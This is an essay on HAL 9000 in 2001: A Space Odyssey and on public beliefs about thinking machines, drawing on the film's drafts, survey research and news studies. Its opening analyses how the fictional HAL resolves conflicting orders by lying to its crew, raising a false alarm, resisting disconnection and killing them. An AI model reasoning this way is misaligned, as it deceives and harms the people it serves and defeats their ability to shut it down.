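2. Do not reveal the real purpose to any crew member who does not already know it.
3. Complete the mission.

The first order requires HAL to reveal the mission's real purpose to everyone aboard who does not know it, and the second forbids this. HAL must break one of the orders if even one such person is aboard. If there are none, HAL obeys both orders because there is nobody for whom it could break either. Logicians call a rule "vacuously true" when there is nothing for it to apply to, in the same sense that a teacher with no pupils has marked every pupil's homework.

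| HAL's choice | Truth | Secrecy | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Bowman and Poole | Obeyed | Broken | Obeyed |
| Keep quiet or lie | Broken | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Accept disconnection | Nothing to report | Obeyed | Broken, as HAL sees it |
| Kill Bowman and Poole | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |

Only the last choice satisfies all three orders. Reactor uses modern AI terms to describe HAL as a machine with no morality, only a "reward function", a measure of success that it tries to maximise. If the crew are all dead, HAL no longer has to lie to them. The third order matters because without it, HAL could have escaped the conflict by letting Bowman switch it off.

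Mission Control could also have emptied *U* harmlessly by telling Bowman and Poole the secret. This would have taken one radio message, which HAL could have requested. Instead, HAL raised a false alarm about the equipment that would have received it.

None of the three orders requires HAL to keep the crew alive. If HAL had such an order, it must have ranked below the others. If it had ranked first, it would have ruled out killing the crew and forced HAL to break one of the other orders. That would have embarrassed the planners, but no one would have died.

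In the earliest draft, the computer was a roughly humanoid robot called Socrates that obeyed Asimov's First Law, which says that a robot may not harm a human being. In a demonstration for a visiting official, its designer tells it to cut off the oxygen to two hibernating volunteers, and Socrates refuses, citing the First Law. In the finished film, HAL kills three hibernating people without being told to, by turning off their life support.

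The drafts in between are stranger. In one, a computer called Athena reports an astronaut's death by recommending that the crew replace him with a spare unit. It also refuses to let Bowman leave because a directive forbids leaving the ship unattended. The Register's *2001* (2018) describes a script in which a benevolent HAL tries to stop its evil twin. This may be the "Other Hal" screenplay of February 1966, which Abrams found in Kubrick's archive and thinks Kubrick wrote mostly by himself.

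### How Kubrick made HAL believable

Kubrick asked scientists what a computer might be able to do by 2001. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, recalled his conversations with Kubrick in Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, an interview recorded in 2011. Kubrick had come mainly to see computer graphics but decided that human animators were still better, so HAL's screens are drawn by hand. Minsky thought he was right. Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected good, well-articulated voices but doubted that the machines would understand much of what they said.

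Minsky says in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron* that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, and that he knew little about HAL except that the film would include an intelligent machine. HAL's behaviour, including the murders, was therefore not Minsky's forecast, though he could perhaps vouch for the voice.

The other adviser writers usually mention is I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good argued that a machine cleverer than people could design still cleverer ones. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, confirms that Kubrick consulted him, but accounts differ on when and where. *In Memoriam* (2009), from Virginia Tech, where Good spent much of his career, places the advice in Hollywood in 1967. A Virginia Tech library blog puts it before his move to the United States that year. If the 1967 date is right, Good can't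 have had much influence on HAL's scenes, because Kubrick finished filming the actors in 1966, although in 1967 he was still changing the film and had not settled on HAL's voice.

Good's influence on the novel is easier to establish. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes that Clarke used the names of Good and Minsky to explain how HAL thinks. In the novel, the two discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, by a process similar to the development of a brain.

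IBM gave technical help and equipment. It designed an elaborate computer room for Athena, but Kubrick wanted something simpler, with devices that actors could use in action scenes. As the plot changed, Kubrick became worried and, in a letter that Abrams quotes, asked his assistant Roger Caras whether IBM knew that a main theme was "a psychotic computer". Caras telephoned IBM's head of public relations and explained that HAL causes deaths. IBM had no objection as long as nobody associated its name with the equipment failure. It later had its logos taken off the *Discovery*'s instrument panels, although they are still visible on other props.

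Each letter of "HAL" comes just before the corresponding letter of "IBM" in the alphabet. Clarke and Kubrick denied intending this, and Clarke said they would have changed the name if they had noticed, since IBM had been helpful. Abrams is sceptical and cites a calculation that the odds against a coincidence were 8,788 to 1. There are 17,576 possible three-letter names, and two of them, HAL and JCN, are IBM with every letter shifted by one place. But writers don't pick names at random, and people look for such patterns after the event, so the figure proves very little.

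Kubrick settled on HAL's voice late, and during filming he sometimes read the computer's lines to the actors himself, in a Bronx accent. He first cast the American actor Martin Balsam, but told Gelmis that Balsam sounded "a little bit too colloquially American". He preferred the bland mid-Atlantic accent of Douglas Rain, a Canadian stage actor, who recorded the part in a day and a half. According to Garfinkel, Rain was told to speak in an emotionless monotone but still varied his timing and pitch slightly, because he understood the words. HAL sounds equally calm when it compliments Bowman's drawings and when it refuses to let him back into the ship.

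Kubrick wanted viewers to take HAL's feelings seriously. In the "Other Hal" screenplay, which Abrams quotes, he described HAL as a conscious being, "capable of pain and pleasure". He told Gelmis that most advanced computer theorists thought a machine that was cleverer than people and learned from experience would inevitably develop fear, love, hate and envy. He named none of these theorists, and Minsky's recollections of his talks with Kubrick include no such claim. Bowman is more careful in the film, telling the BBC that HAL acts as if it has emotions, but that nobody can truthfully say whether it does.

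### Reviews and later fame

The film received lukewarm reviews and puzzled viewers, according to the introduction to a 1968 interview reproduced by ArchivioKubrick. Michael Benson, interviewed in Science Friday's *50 Years Ago, the Odyssey to Craft 2001*, attributes this partly to the first audiences, who were mostly older and not ready for an experimental film. The first version was also about 20 minutes longer. Kubrick shortened it within days, and younger audiences soon made the film a hit.

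Some critics complained that HAL was more interesting than the astronauts. Kubrick replied that HAL was the central character of that part of the film, and that everyone would have recognised it as the best role if HAL had been human. Other critics wrote about the voice. In reviews that Abrams quotes, the Los Angeles Times called the computer "epicene" and Newsweek compared its behaviour to one side of a gay couple's quarrel. Kubrick told Gelmis that HAL was a "straight" computer. The Christian Science Monitor likened HAL to Hitler, as a false version of the superman. Abrams chose these lines for an essay about Kubrick's Jewishness and HAL's gender, so they are not a fair sample of the reviews, but none of them treats HAL as a prediction about computers.

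Later references to HAL show that people recognised it, but not that they expected real computers to behave like it. In *Mad* magazine's parody, as Bowman disconnects HAL, it complains that he never telephoned. Apple used HAL in a 1999 advertisement about the millennium bug, and the American Film Institute ranked it thirteenth among film villains. Mother Jones' *HAL Hath No Fury* (2001) is a spoof interview with HAL as an old actor who kept fluffing his line about the AE-35 unit, a joke that works only for readers who remember the line. *2001* calls HAL arguably the most influential homicidal AI in cinema.

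By the film's fiftieth anniversary, some scholars thought the fear was out of date. In *Kubrick's AI nightmare, 50 years later* (2018), the philosopher Catherine Stinson says an earlier worry about machines with priorities different from ours had given way to concern about machines that reproduce human faults on a large scale. Tim Blackmore, who had taught the film for more than a decade, was more nervous about the listening devices that companies sell for people's homes than about a robot uprising. They were speaking four years before ChatGPT, and the older worry has since become a large field of research.

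### HAL's abilities in 1997 and 2026

Computer scientists used HAL's birthday as an occasion to check on progress. HAL says in the film that it became operational on 12 January 1992, but the novel gives the year as 1997, and MIT Press published *HAL's Legacy* in January 1997. Its editor, David Stork, had asked specialists to compare HAL's abilities with those of real machines. *HAL Origins*, a copy of the book's opening chapter, summarises their answers, and Garfinkel added forecasts with dates in Wired. These 1997 assessments look very different when compared with the systems of late 2026.

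| HAL's ability | Verdict in 1997 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | Only a few dozen people could still beat the best program | Programs on an ordinary phone beat every human player |
| Recognising speech | Large-vocabulary programs needed a pause after each word | Phones transcribe normal conversation |
| Lip-reading | Perhaps the gist of a conversation within ten years | Programs can do it, though less reliably than they transcribe sound |
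| Speaking naturally | Mechanical, except with prepared phrases | Listeners can mistake a synthetic voice for a person |
| Seeing | Separate programs for separate tasks | One system can describe almost any photograph |
| Understanding language | Unsolved, and perhaps 10 to 30 years away | Systems converse on almost any subject, with some errors |
| Planning | Difficult even with toy blocks | Systems work for long stretches on software and research |
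| Having emotions | Open | Systems express emotions easily, but whether they feel any is still open |

Speech recognition, for example, was still very limited. After more than 40 years of research, AT&T had a telephone system that understood six words and phrases, such as "collect" and "operator", and saved the company an estimated $150 million a year. Dictation programs recognised 60,000 words but made users pause after each one. Garfinkel expected continuous dictation by 2001, and the first general-purpose product came out within months of his prediction.

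Clarke objected to the lip-reading scene because he thought the image of a speaker's mouth did not contain enough information, but Kubrick insisted on it for dramatic reasons. Stork's systems used video alongside sound to distinguish words such as "me" and "knee", which sound alike but look different. Kubrick turned out to be closer to the truth. In 2016, researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind reported a program that transcribed silent television footage much better than a professional lip-reader, although it still got about half the words wrong. HAL had a harder job, since it saw the astronauts from the side and through a window.

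Stork suspected that describing an arbitrary scene, such as a sunset over a fishing village, would be among the last things computers learned to do. He had good reason, since the task combines vision with common sense. One researcher told Garfinkel that a program could recognise a particular helmet but not helmets in general, so it could not notice, as HAL does, that Bowman has gone outside without one. Chatbots can now describe scenes like the fishing village from a photograph, so Stork was wrong about the order of progress, though he was probably right that a program would need a lot of general knowledge first.

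The contributors disagreed most about how to give a machine that knowledge. Doug Lenat's team had been typing common sense into a database called Cyc for 13 years and had reached about two million entries, including the fact that people who die stay dead. Lenat hoped it would be making discoveries by 2001. Ray Kurzweil wanted to scan a human brain and copy it. Minsky thought researchers had moved on to practical problems too early and had neglected the general principles of learning and reasoning. Dennett favored Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT that was supposed to learn about the world through a kind of childhood.

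Researchers succeeded by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text and then on images and sound. Dennett was right that learning would beat hand-coding, but the machine did not need a body. Clarke's novel is surprisingly close to this method, since HAL learns its English during "the fleeting weeks of his electronic childhood". Garfinkel estimated that machines would understand language sometime between 2007 and 2027. ChatGPT's release in 2022 falls inside that range if one accepts that such systems understand language at all, which some philosophers don't.

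HAL also has sole charge of a ship with people aboard, and real systems resemble it least in this respect. Onboard computers already largely controlled the Voyager probes in the late 1970s, but they ran narrow programs that engineers could test thoroughly. In *HAL's Legacy*, Ravishankar Iyer thought engineers could make HAL's hardware reliable enough for a long mission but was less confident about the software. General-purpose AI in 2026 can do most of what HAL does in conversation, but it still makes mistakes that are hard to predict, and no space agency is known to have given such a system control of a crew's air supply.

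## What people believed about computers from 1946 to 2016

When HAL reached cinemas in 1968, Americans had been reading about thinking machines in newspapers for 22 years. Few had ever seen a computer, and most of what they knew came from the press. Their beliefs before the film limit how much of the fear of computers can be blamed on HAL.

### ENIAC and the "electronic brain"

Engineers at the Moore School in Philadelphia built ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer, in secret during the Second World War to calculate the paths of artillery shells. The US War Department unveiled it on 14 February 1946. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, a study of the press coverage, recounts how the mathematician Arthur Burks told reporters he would add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button. The machine finished before they looked up. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, while the shell would have taken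 30 seconds to land and people with desk calculators needed three days to do the calculation. The hosts had reasons to impress the reporters, since several leading engineers had dismissed ENIAC as a waste of public money and the Moore School wanted funds for a successor.

Martin collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and sorted the words in their headlines. The New York Herald Tribune described an electronic "brain" that solved a 100-year problem in two hours. The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin said the brain thought faster than Einstein, and the New York Journal-American called it the Army's "robot brain". The New York Post told readers that the machine wouldn't mind the baby yet. The Los Alamos Times called ENIAC a "mathematical Frankenstein", but meant this as praise for a fast machine that made no mistakes. Newspapers also printed photographs of small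 human figures inside a huge room of wires and lights. Martin thinks the people look like servants of the machine, as in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927).

Her sample is limited to articles from the records of a later court case over computer patents, which included the private papers of John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors. She assumes that these articles represent the coverage as a whole, and she gives no tally for the full set. In the examples she lists, eight headlines appear under "brain" (one of them only a pun on "brainchild"), five under "robot" and eleven under "calculator or computer". The New York Times, for instance, reported that an electronic computer might speed up engineering. A reader in 1946 could therefore have read a fairly sober account, depending on the newspaper.

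The engineers objected to the brain comparison from the first day. The War Department warned that ENIAC did not replace creative thinking, and the New York Journal-American printed the warning under its "robot brain" headline. Mauchly told the Baltimore Sun much the same. That autumn he explained to a school pupil that the machine could do arithmetic but knew no algebra, so a person had to work out the steps first, and faster machines would therefore make mathematicians more necessary.

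In Britain, the physicist Douglas Hartree described ENIAC soberly in the journal Nature in October 1946. The Times of London followed with an article headed "An Electronic Brain". Hartree complained in a letter, which the newspaper printed under a headline that called the term misleading. At about the same time, a government department issued a press release calling the country's own planned computer a "new automatic brain". Alan Turing, who had designed the computer, told a reporter that no machine could completely replace the human brain and that the fashion for belittling human reason led "straight to Nazism".

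These corrections had little effect, partly because they appeared below the headline, which is what casual readers see. But experts such as von Neumann and Berkeley also compared computers to brains, so the press was not solely to blame.

Martin concludes that this coverage shaped public perception for decades. That is plausible, because most people had no other source of information about computers, but it is hard to prove. Nobody had surveyed the public before the headlines appeared, and the survey she relies on most came 17 years later. She also cites research that treats the press as a contributing cause of people's beliefs rather than the main one.

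### IBM's campaign and *Desk Set*

A machine that could think could presumably do an office worker's job. Time magazine asked in 1950 whether man could build a superman, and a few years later Collier's asked its readers whether a mechanical brain could replace them. Fortune expected "office robots" to remove people from clerical work. According to *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, a chapter from a history of computer programmers, IBM began working in the early 1950s to reassure the public that computers were not about to take over human affairs.

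One product of this effort was *Desk Set* (1957), a romantic comedy that IBM partly sponsored. Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who brings a computer called EMERAC into a broadcasting company's reference library, and Katharine Hepburn plays the head librarian, who wrongly suspects that it will replace her and her colleagues. When a technician asks for information on the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, the computer malfunctions and is repaired with a hairpin. IBM supplied the equipment and trained operators, and the film opens in an IBM showroom. A reviewer wrote that automation was plainly no menace to Hepburn.

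The same chapter points out that viewers with less skilled jobs had less reason to feel reassured. A second EMERAC is already in use in the payroll department, and the film never mentions what happened to the payroll staff. In reality, computers did not displace office workers on a large scale in the 1950s, and most of the resistance to them came from managers.

*Desk Set* may have calmed the fear of computers without changing the belief behind it. The staff call the machine "Emmy", and it has a personality, though a dim one. *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), a comedy with Steve McQueen, is similar. *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N*, an online essay about computers on screen, describes a scientist in the film who denies that the ship's computer can think just after mentioning its cortex, nerves and grey matter. The plot is a scheme to use the computer to win at roulette. Several screen computers of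 the 1960s served gamblers and petty criminals in this way, so HAL was not typical of the machines audiences had seen.

IBM's campaign evidently did not settle the matter, because the company's own researcher found plenty of unease in 1963.

### Two beliefs in the same head

In May 1963, Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, had interviewers speak to a scientifically selected cross-section of 3,000 Americans. He presented the figures at conferences in 1964, explained the findings without percentages in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966, and published an academic article on the survey in 1970.

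Agnir (1989), in *A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges*, reprints 17 of Lee's statements. They fall roughly into three sets:

- Seven praise the computer. It speeds up scientific progress, for example, or will free people to do more interesting and imaginative things.
- Five are about a machine with extraordinary powers. According to them, computers can think as people do, make you feel that machines can be smarter than people, have no limit to what they can do, stagger the imagination, and are "kind of strange and frightening".
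- Five are about the consequences for people, such as unemployment or machines that one day run our lives.

Lee expected to find a range of opinions but found two "completely independent currents" of thought and emotion. The mainstream opinion, the tool belief, was that the computer is a useful instrument of human purposes. The other, the thinking-machine belief, was that the computer is an autonomous thing that thinks and may outdo people. Lee described this second belief as an undercurrent with strong emotional significance.

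People's answers about the usefulness of computers did not predict their answers about machine thinking, so the results do not show a public divided into enthusiasts and worriers.

A secretary interviewed in 1963 could have agreed with eight of Lee's statements, four from each set, without contradicting herself. From the first set, she could have agreed that computers matter to the space programme, speed up science, help large companies run efficiently and will free people for better work. From the second, she could have agreed that they can think like a human being, that they may be smarter than people, that there is no limit to what they can do and that they are a little frightening. The first four statements concern what the computer is good for, and the other four concern what sort of thing it is.

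A pollster who wanted a single score for "attitude to computers" might subtract a respondent's worried answers from the favourable ones. The table shows the resulting scores for four imaginary respondents.

| Respondent | Tool statements accepted | Thinking-machine statements accepted | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Engineer | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Retired shopkeeper | 0 | 4 | −4 |
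| Farmer with no interest in computers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a single score, the secretary and the farmer get the same result, although she has strong feelings about computers and he has none. Using two scores makes the difference obvious.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of Americans held the tool belief and 30% held the thinking-machine belief. If the two were independent, 24% would hold both, which is 30% of the 80%. The thinking-machine belief would then be as common among people who held the tool belief as among those who didn't. If people who held one belief had tended to reject the other, the overlap would have been smaller, with a minimum of 10%. Persuading people that computers were useful, as IBM was trying to do, would therefore not necessarily stop them from thinking of computers as minds.

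Lee also listed common misconceptions. Many people thought that a computer could solve any problem and always gave the right answer, because they assumed it was as accurate at everything else as it was at arithmetic. They knew little about programmers and did not see the human work behind the machine's results. Lee admitted that the industry's enthusiasm might have encouraged these beliefs. HAL's boast that no computer of its type had ever made a mistake would have sounded familiar to this public.

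Lee attributed the unease mainly to the idea of "some sort of science-fiction machine" that could do what people had thought only the human mind could do, rather than to the loss of jobs. He compared the effect to that of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, who had each made humanity seem less special.

Unease was lower among people who knew something about computers. Lee compared college-educated people without technical training and found less unease among those who met computers indirectly, through their work or acquaintances. Unease was almost absent among people in direct contact with the machines. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had found much the same in about 60 users of a shared computer at MIT, and thought the anxiety would pass as computers became ordinary. Lee was less sure, because he suspected that non-technical people might react differently to programs that adapted to them and held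 a conversation. Attitudes may also affect familiarity, since people who find computers frightening can avoid them.

The questions were not quite neutral. One statement called computers "electronic brain machines", so the interviewers repeated the newspapers' metaphor while asking people whether they believed it. The thinking-machine statements also mixed beliefs, expectations and feelings. A respondent could find computers amazing without believing that they think. Still, Lee's interviewers spoke to a large national sample, and they asked directly about thinking, which many later interviewers did not do.

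### The surveys of 1971 to 1991

Time magazine and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an association of professional bodies, conducted the next large American survey in 1971. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), an article in the journal Computer, seems to describe the same survey, and its title is a fair summary. According to Martin, a significant number of people in 1971 still thought of computers as awesome thinking machines. Most of the percentages later writers quoted from the survey concern how companies and governments used computers.

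In 1975, the magazine Creative Computing asked 843 people in the United States and Germany some similar questions. Ahl (1976), in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, compared the answers with those of 1971 and concluded that people had become more optimistic in most areas, apart from credit records. The percentages below are of people who agreed with each statement, and a dash means Ahl gave no 1971 figure.

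| Statement | 1971, adults | 1975, adults | 1975, young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number | 54% | 37% | 40% |
| Credit-rating data banks are a worthwhile use of computers | 75% | 64% | 64% |
| A person today cannot escape the influence of computers | About 92% | 92% | 67% |
| Computers are a tool, just like a hammer or lathe | – | 73% | 61% |
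| Computers will create as many jobs as they eliminate | – | 63% | 40% |
| Computers are beyond the understanding of the typical person | – | 25% | 31% |

The fall from 54% to 37% on the first line is not good evidence of a large change over those four years, because the samples are too different. About a third of the people in the 1975 survey had training or experience in computing, and Lee had found that such people were less uneasy. That is about 281 of the 843 respondents, and only 300 respondents were adults, so most of the adults may have had a computing background. Some of the respondents were also German. Ahl calls the adults a relatively balanced cross-section but does not describe any random selection. The write-up is also unreliable, since its text gives the share of young people and students as 36%, while the table of results in Creative Computing lists 543 young people among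 the 843, which is 64%.

Approval of credit data banks fell from 75% to 64%, and this result is perhaps more believable, because a sample friendly to computers should have raised the figure. The fall suggests growing worry about what institutions did with personal records, and later polling is consistent with this. The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported a national survey by Louis Harris in which 60% of Americans said that computers had improved the quality of life, but slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy. Four in five thought computers made it easier to get confidential information improperly.

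None of the 17 statements in the 1975 survey is about whether computers can think. The closest is the one about the hammer and the lathe, but it is a poor substitute, because Lee's results imply that many of the 73% of adults who called the computer a tool could also have believed it had a mind.

Perry Morrison reused Lee's questionnaire in Australia, in a survey that Martin dates to 1981 and Morrison published in 1983. According to Agnir, Morrison saw a shift towards negative attitudes over the previous ten years, with concern that computers would put people out of work and dehumanise them. The Australians also worried about the control that computers might gain over their lives. Because the surveys were 18 years apart and in different countries, they can't show whether the difference in results reflects a real change over time or a difference between Australians and Americans.

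Turnipseed and Burns published another American study in 1991. Martin writes that in this study and in the surveys of 1963, 1971 and 1981, a significant number of people still regarded computers as awesome thinking machines. Her summary is decent evidence that the belief survived the arrival of the home computer, which Neisser might not have expected. But she gives no percentages for any of the four, so her summary can't show whether the belief became more or less common.

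It is also unclear how much favourable survey answers reveal about people's willingness to use computers themselves. Agnir describes a study at the University of London in which physiology teachers spoke very favourably about computers in teaching. The researcher then had programs written for their courses and offered them computers, but none of the teachers used the computers. In another study, 450 American schoolteachers were very positive about educational computing in general but less keen to have a computer in their own classroom. The surveys above consist mostly of statements about computers in general, which probably attract the most favourable answers.

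Personality may also affect opinions of computers. Two experiments with students, both using Lee's scale, found that those who felt in control of their own lives had better opinions of computers. Lee had found that optimists were especially likely to see the computer as beneficial. These surveys may therefore have partly measured a general outlook on life, which need not come from films about computers.

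### Three decades of the New York Times

Surveys with the same questions and comparable samples do not exist for most of this period, so *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) used newspaper articles instead. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found just over 8,000. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for its relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then counted the articles for each year and adjusted for the total number the newspaper published.

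Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when the industry's boom collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level. Worry that AI would take jobs increased sharply towards the end, as did hopes for its use in medicine. Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988.

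One newspaper could thus contain both optimism and the fear of losing control, much as one person could hold both of Lee's beliefs. An overall measure of mood would not have shown that the fear was growing.

The figure for loss of control is uncertain, however. The workers found only 231 mentions of it in 30 years, fewer than eight a year, so a few articles could greatly change the percentage for an early year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear if only one of the three workers had marked it. They checked this rule on a different fear, the military use of AI, and found that 81% of the marked paragraphs expressed it. Requiring two votes would have removed the false positives but missed 41% of the real cases. If the rule worked equally well for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes.

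The study's definition of "loss of control" also used fiction to illustrate the fear, with Skynet and *Ex Machina* as its examples. This doesn't make the count wrong, but it could include both an article about a new *Terminator* film and one about a warning from scientists.

The warnings do seem to explain some of the increase. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 article about computer scientists who met at Asilomar in California to discuss whether their research needed limits. Horvitz co-chaired that panel, so he had helped to make some of the news in his own study. A 2015 article cites the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. By contrast, the link between AI and the subject heading "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, well before the fear of losing control rose sharply. But articles about AI in fiction also became more common over the 30 years, so the newspaper's evidence on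 fiction's role is mixed.

A newspaper's articles don't directly show what its readers think, let alone the whole country, so Fast and Horvitz also looked at posts from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit. They trained a program to recognise the fear of losing control and found that it rose there too. But Reddit's users don't represent the public either, and many of them were presumably discussing the same news.

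Only short summaries of articles can be searched for the years before 1986. In the summaries from 1956 to 1986, the first mention of AI is from 1977, nine years after the release of *2001*. Robots appear 247 times. In the 1950s they are mostly missiles, and in the following two decades mostly spacecraft. The first article expressing concern about AI and jobs and the first report of a robot killing a worker, in an accident with a factory arm, both date from the early 1980s.

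### Why HAL cannot have started it

Lee's interviewers measured the thinking-machine belief in May 1963, before Kubrick and Clarke had begun to write *2001*, which opened in April 1968. HAL therefore did not create the belief that computers think, the belief that they are infallible, or the unease that accompanied these beliefs.

This argument only covers the origin of the belief. HAL could still have made it stronger, spread it to more people or changed what they feared. Lee found unease about a machine that outdoes people and makes them feel inferior. One of his statements says that machines may someday be "running our lives for us", but none mentions violence or a computer that refuses an order. It is quite possible that Americans already believed in thinking machines and that HAL added the idea that such a machine could have a motive for murder. Finding out would have required asking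 similar groups of Americans the same questions shortly before and after the film came out. The AFIPS/Time survey took place three years after the film, but the published comparisons with other years are about credit records, dehumanisation and whether anyone can escape the influence of computers.

A better argument for fiction's influence is that HAL was not the only possible source of the unease. Čapek's play *R.U.R.* was more than 40 years old when Lee's interviewers began, and *Frankenstein* was almost 150. The journalists who covered ENIAC had grown up with such stories and borrowed words from them, including "robot" from *R.U.R.* and, in the Los Alamos Times, "Frankenstein". If people formed their idea of the computer from newspapers that took some of their vocabulary from fiction, then fiction may have influenced even those who never read a science fiction magazine. Lee described the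 source of the unease as a "science-fiction machine".

The borrowed words are weaker evidence than they seem. By the 1950s, the New York Times could describe a guided missile as an almost human robot, so the word no longer reliably called up Čapek's rebellious workers. The Los Alamos machine called a Frankenstein was merely good at arithmetic. "Brain", the most important metaphor, came as much from scientists as from novelists. The public may also have influenced the film. Kubrick and Clarke wrote HAL for audiences who already thought that computers didn't make mistakes, and the story depends on their shock when HAL makes one.

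By 1963, fiction, journalism and the engineers' own language had been mixing for at least 17 years, and Lee's survey can't separate their influences. None of the 17 statements that Agnir reprints is about what people had read or watched, so we can't tell from them whether readers of robot stories held the thinking-machine belief more often than other people.

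## Whether films changed what people believed

*2001* came too late to give Americans the idea of a thinking machine, but it and later films may still have changed how people felt about one. Anyone who says that films made the public afraid of AI is making four claims at once:

1. People have seen the stories, or have heard enough about them to know what happens.
2. They remember the stories when someone mentions AI.
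3. They use the stories when they judge real AI.
4. They would judge it differently if the stories did not exist.

Researchers have good evidence that people know and remember the stories. The evidence that people rely on them when judging real AI is much patchier, and hardly anyone has tested what people would think of AI without the stories. For example, a teacher who jokes about Skynet whenever her phone corrects her spelling remembers *The Terminator*, but she may judge her school's new AI system entirely by how much marking it saves her.

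### Three ways a film could change a belief

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a medium or genre makes viewers see the real world as more like the one it shows. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of watching a lot of television, and later researchers applied it to single genres such as science fiction. If the theory is right, the effect should grow with the amount people watch and take years to build. Researchers distinguish first-order cultivation, which changes estimates of how common or likely something is, from second-order cultivation, which changes attitudes.

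In *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to AI that could match people across most intellectual work. They compare exposure to news and to entertainment, and their subtitle says the "cognitive and emotional pathways" of the two diverge. If so, people's forecasts for such AI and their feelings about it may come from different media.

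The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that readers who are absorbed in a story, a state called narrative transportation, end up with beliefs closer to the story's. Later work suggests that this is partly because they are too busy following the story to question it. On this theory, how gripping people find a film matters more than how many hours they watch, and a single film might be enough to change their beliefs.

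In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely because an example comes easily to mind. Someone who has just heard a joke about the Terminator, even if they have never seen the film, should rate a machine uprising as more likely than they would have an hour earlier. The effect should fade as they think of other things.

Cultivation predicts the largest change in beliefs in someone who has half-watched robot films for twenty years. Narrative transportation predicts it in someone who saw *Ex Machina* once and could not stop thinking about it, and availability predicts it in someone who dislikes science fiction but saw a Skynet joke online this morning. Real viewers are harder to sort, because people who watch a lot of science fiction probably also find it absorbing and have more examples to remember.

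Under these theories, whether films make people more afraid of AI depends on which films they watch. Friendly machines are common in fiction, so watching a lot of science fiction could make people more hopeful. Availability gives the best reason to expect fear, because HAL and the Terminator are easier to recall than a helpful robot from an obscure novel.

### What people picture when they think of AI

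In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Some answers fell into more than one category.

| First thought | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology in general, such as "robots" or "computers" | 935 | 48% |
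| Danger or loss of control | 260 | 13% |
| Science fiction | 203 | 11% |
| A particular product or use, such as Siri | 174 | 9% |
| Benefits to society | 172 | 9% |

*The Terminator* or Skynet came up 35 times, *I, Robot* 15 times, and HAL or *2001* ten times, so HAL was the first thought of about one American in 200. This surely understates how many people knew of him, since the question asked for one thought and many respondents typed a single word. But the counts also show that most people could think about AI without starting from a film.

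People who watched more science fiction were somewhat more likely to name it. The coefficient of 0.28 means each step up a four-step viewing scale raised the odds by about a third. The article also gives an odds ratio of 10.02, which doesn't match that coefficient and looks like a misprint. People who watched more were no more likely to mention a danger, such as a machine takeover or mass unemployment.

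People who named a work of fiction were also about as supportive of AI as everyone else, while those who named a danger were less supportive by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Many people who named "Terminator" therefore seem to have been making a word association rather than expressing an opinion about AI.

The public sounded gloomier about AI than the news did. Brewer and colleagues examined 114 news stories from the same months as the survey and found that 55% presented AI as social progress and 33% as a danger. Survey respondents mentioned danger more often than progress. Films do not appear to explain the difference, because the people who watched the most science fiction were not the most likely to mention danger.

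Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans that spring, with quotas for age, education and gender. From a list of images of AI, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. Only 228, or 19%, thought AI could take over the world, while 624 thought it could replace human jobs.

Respondents also rated how 15 films, series and games portray AI. For *2001*, 21% called the portrayal positive, 19% negative and just under half mixed. For the *Terminator* series, 35% called it negative and 16% positive. The ratings for *2001* are mild for a film in which the computer kills four people, perhaps because HAL is polite, or because some respondents had never seen the film or had not seen it for a long time.

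For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT's release, and half in 2024–25. Only 15 said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced their views, though seven of them had mentioned it.

The interviewers asked the students to describe a very bad future with AI and a very good one, regardless of how likely each was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students actually expected. The students described the bad futures quickly, with plots and settings, and about a third used a film title as shorthand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were short and vague, and many amounted to better healthcare or a robot that washes the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference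 the "imagination gap".

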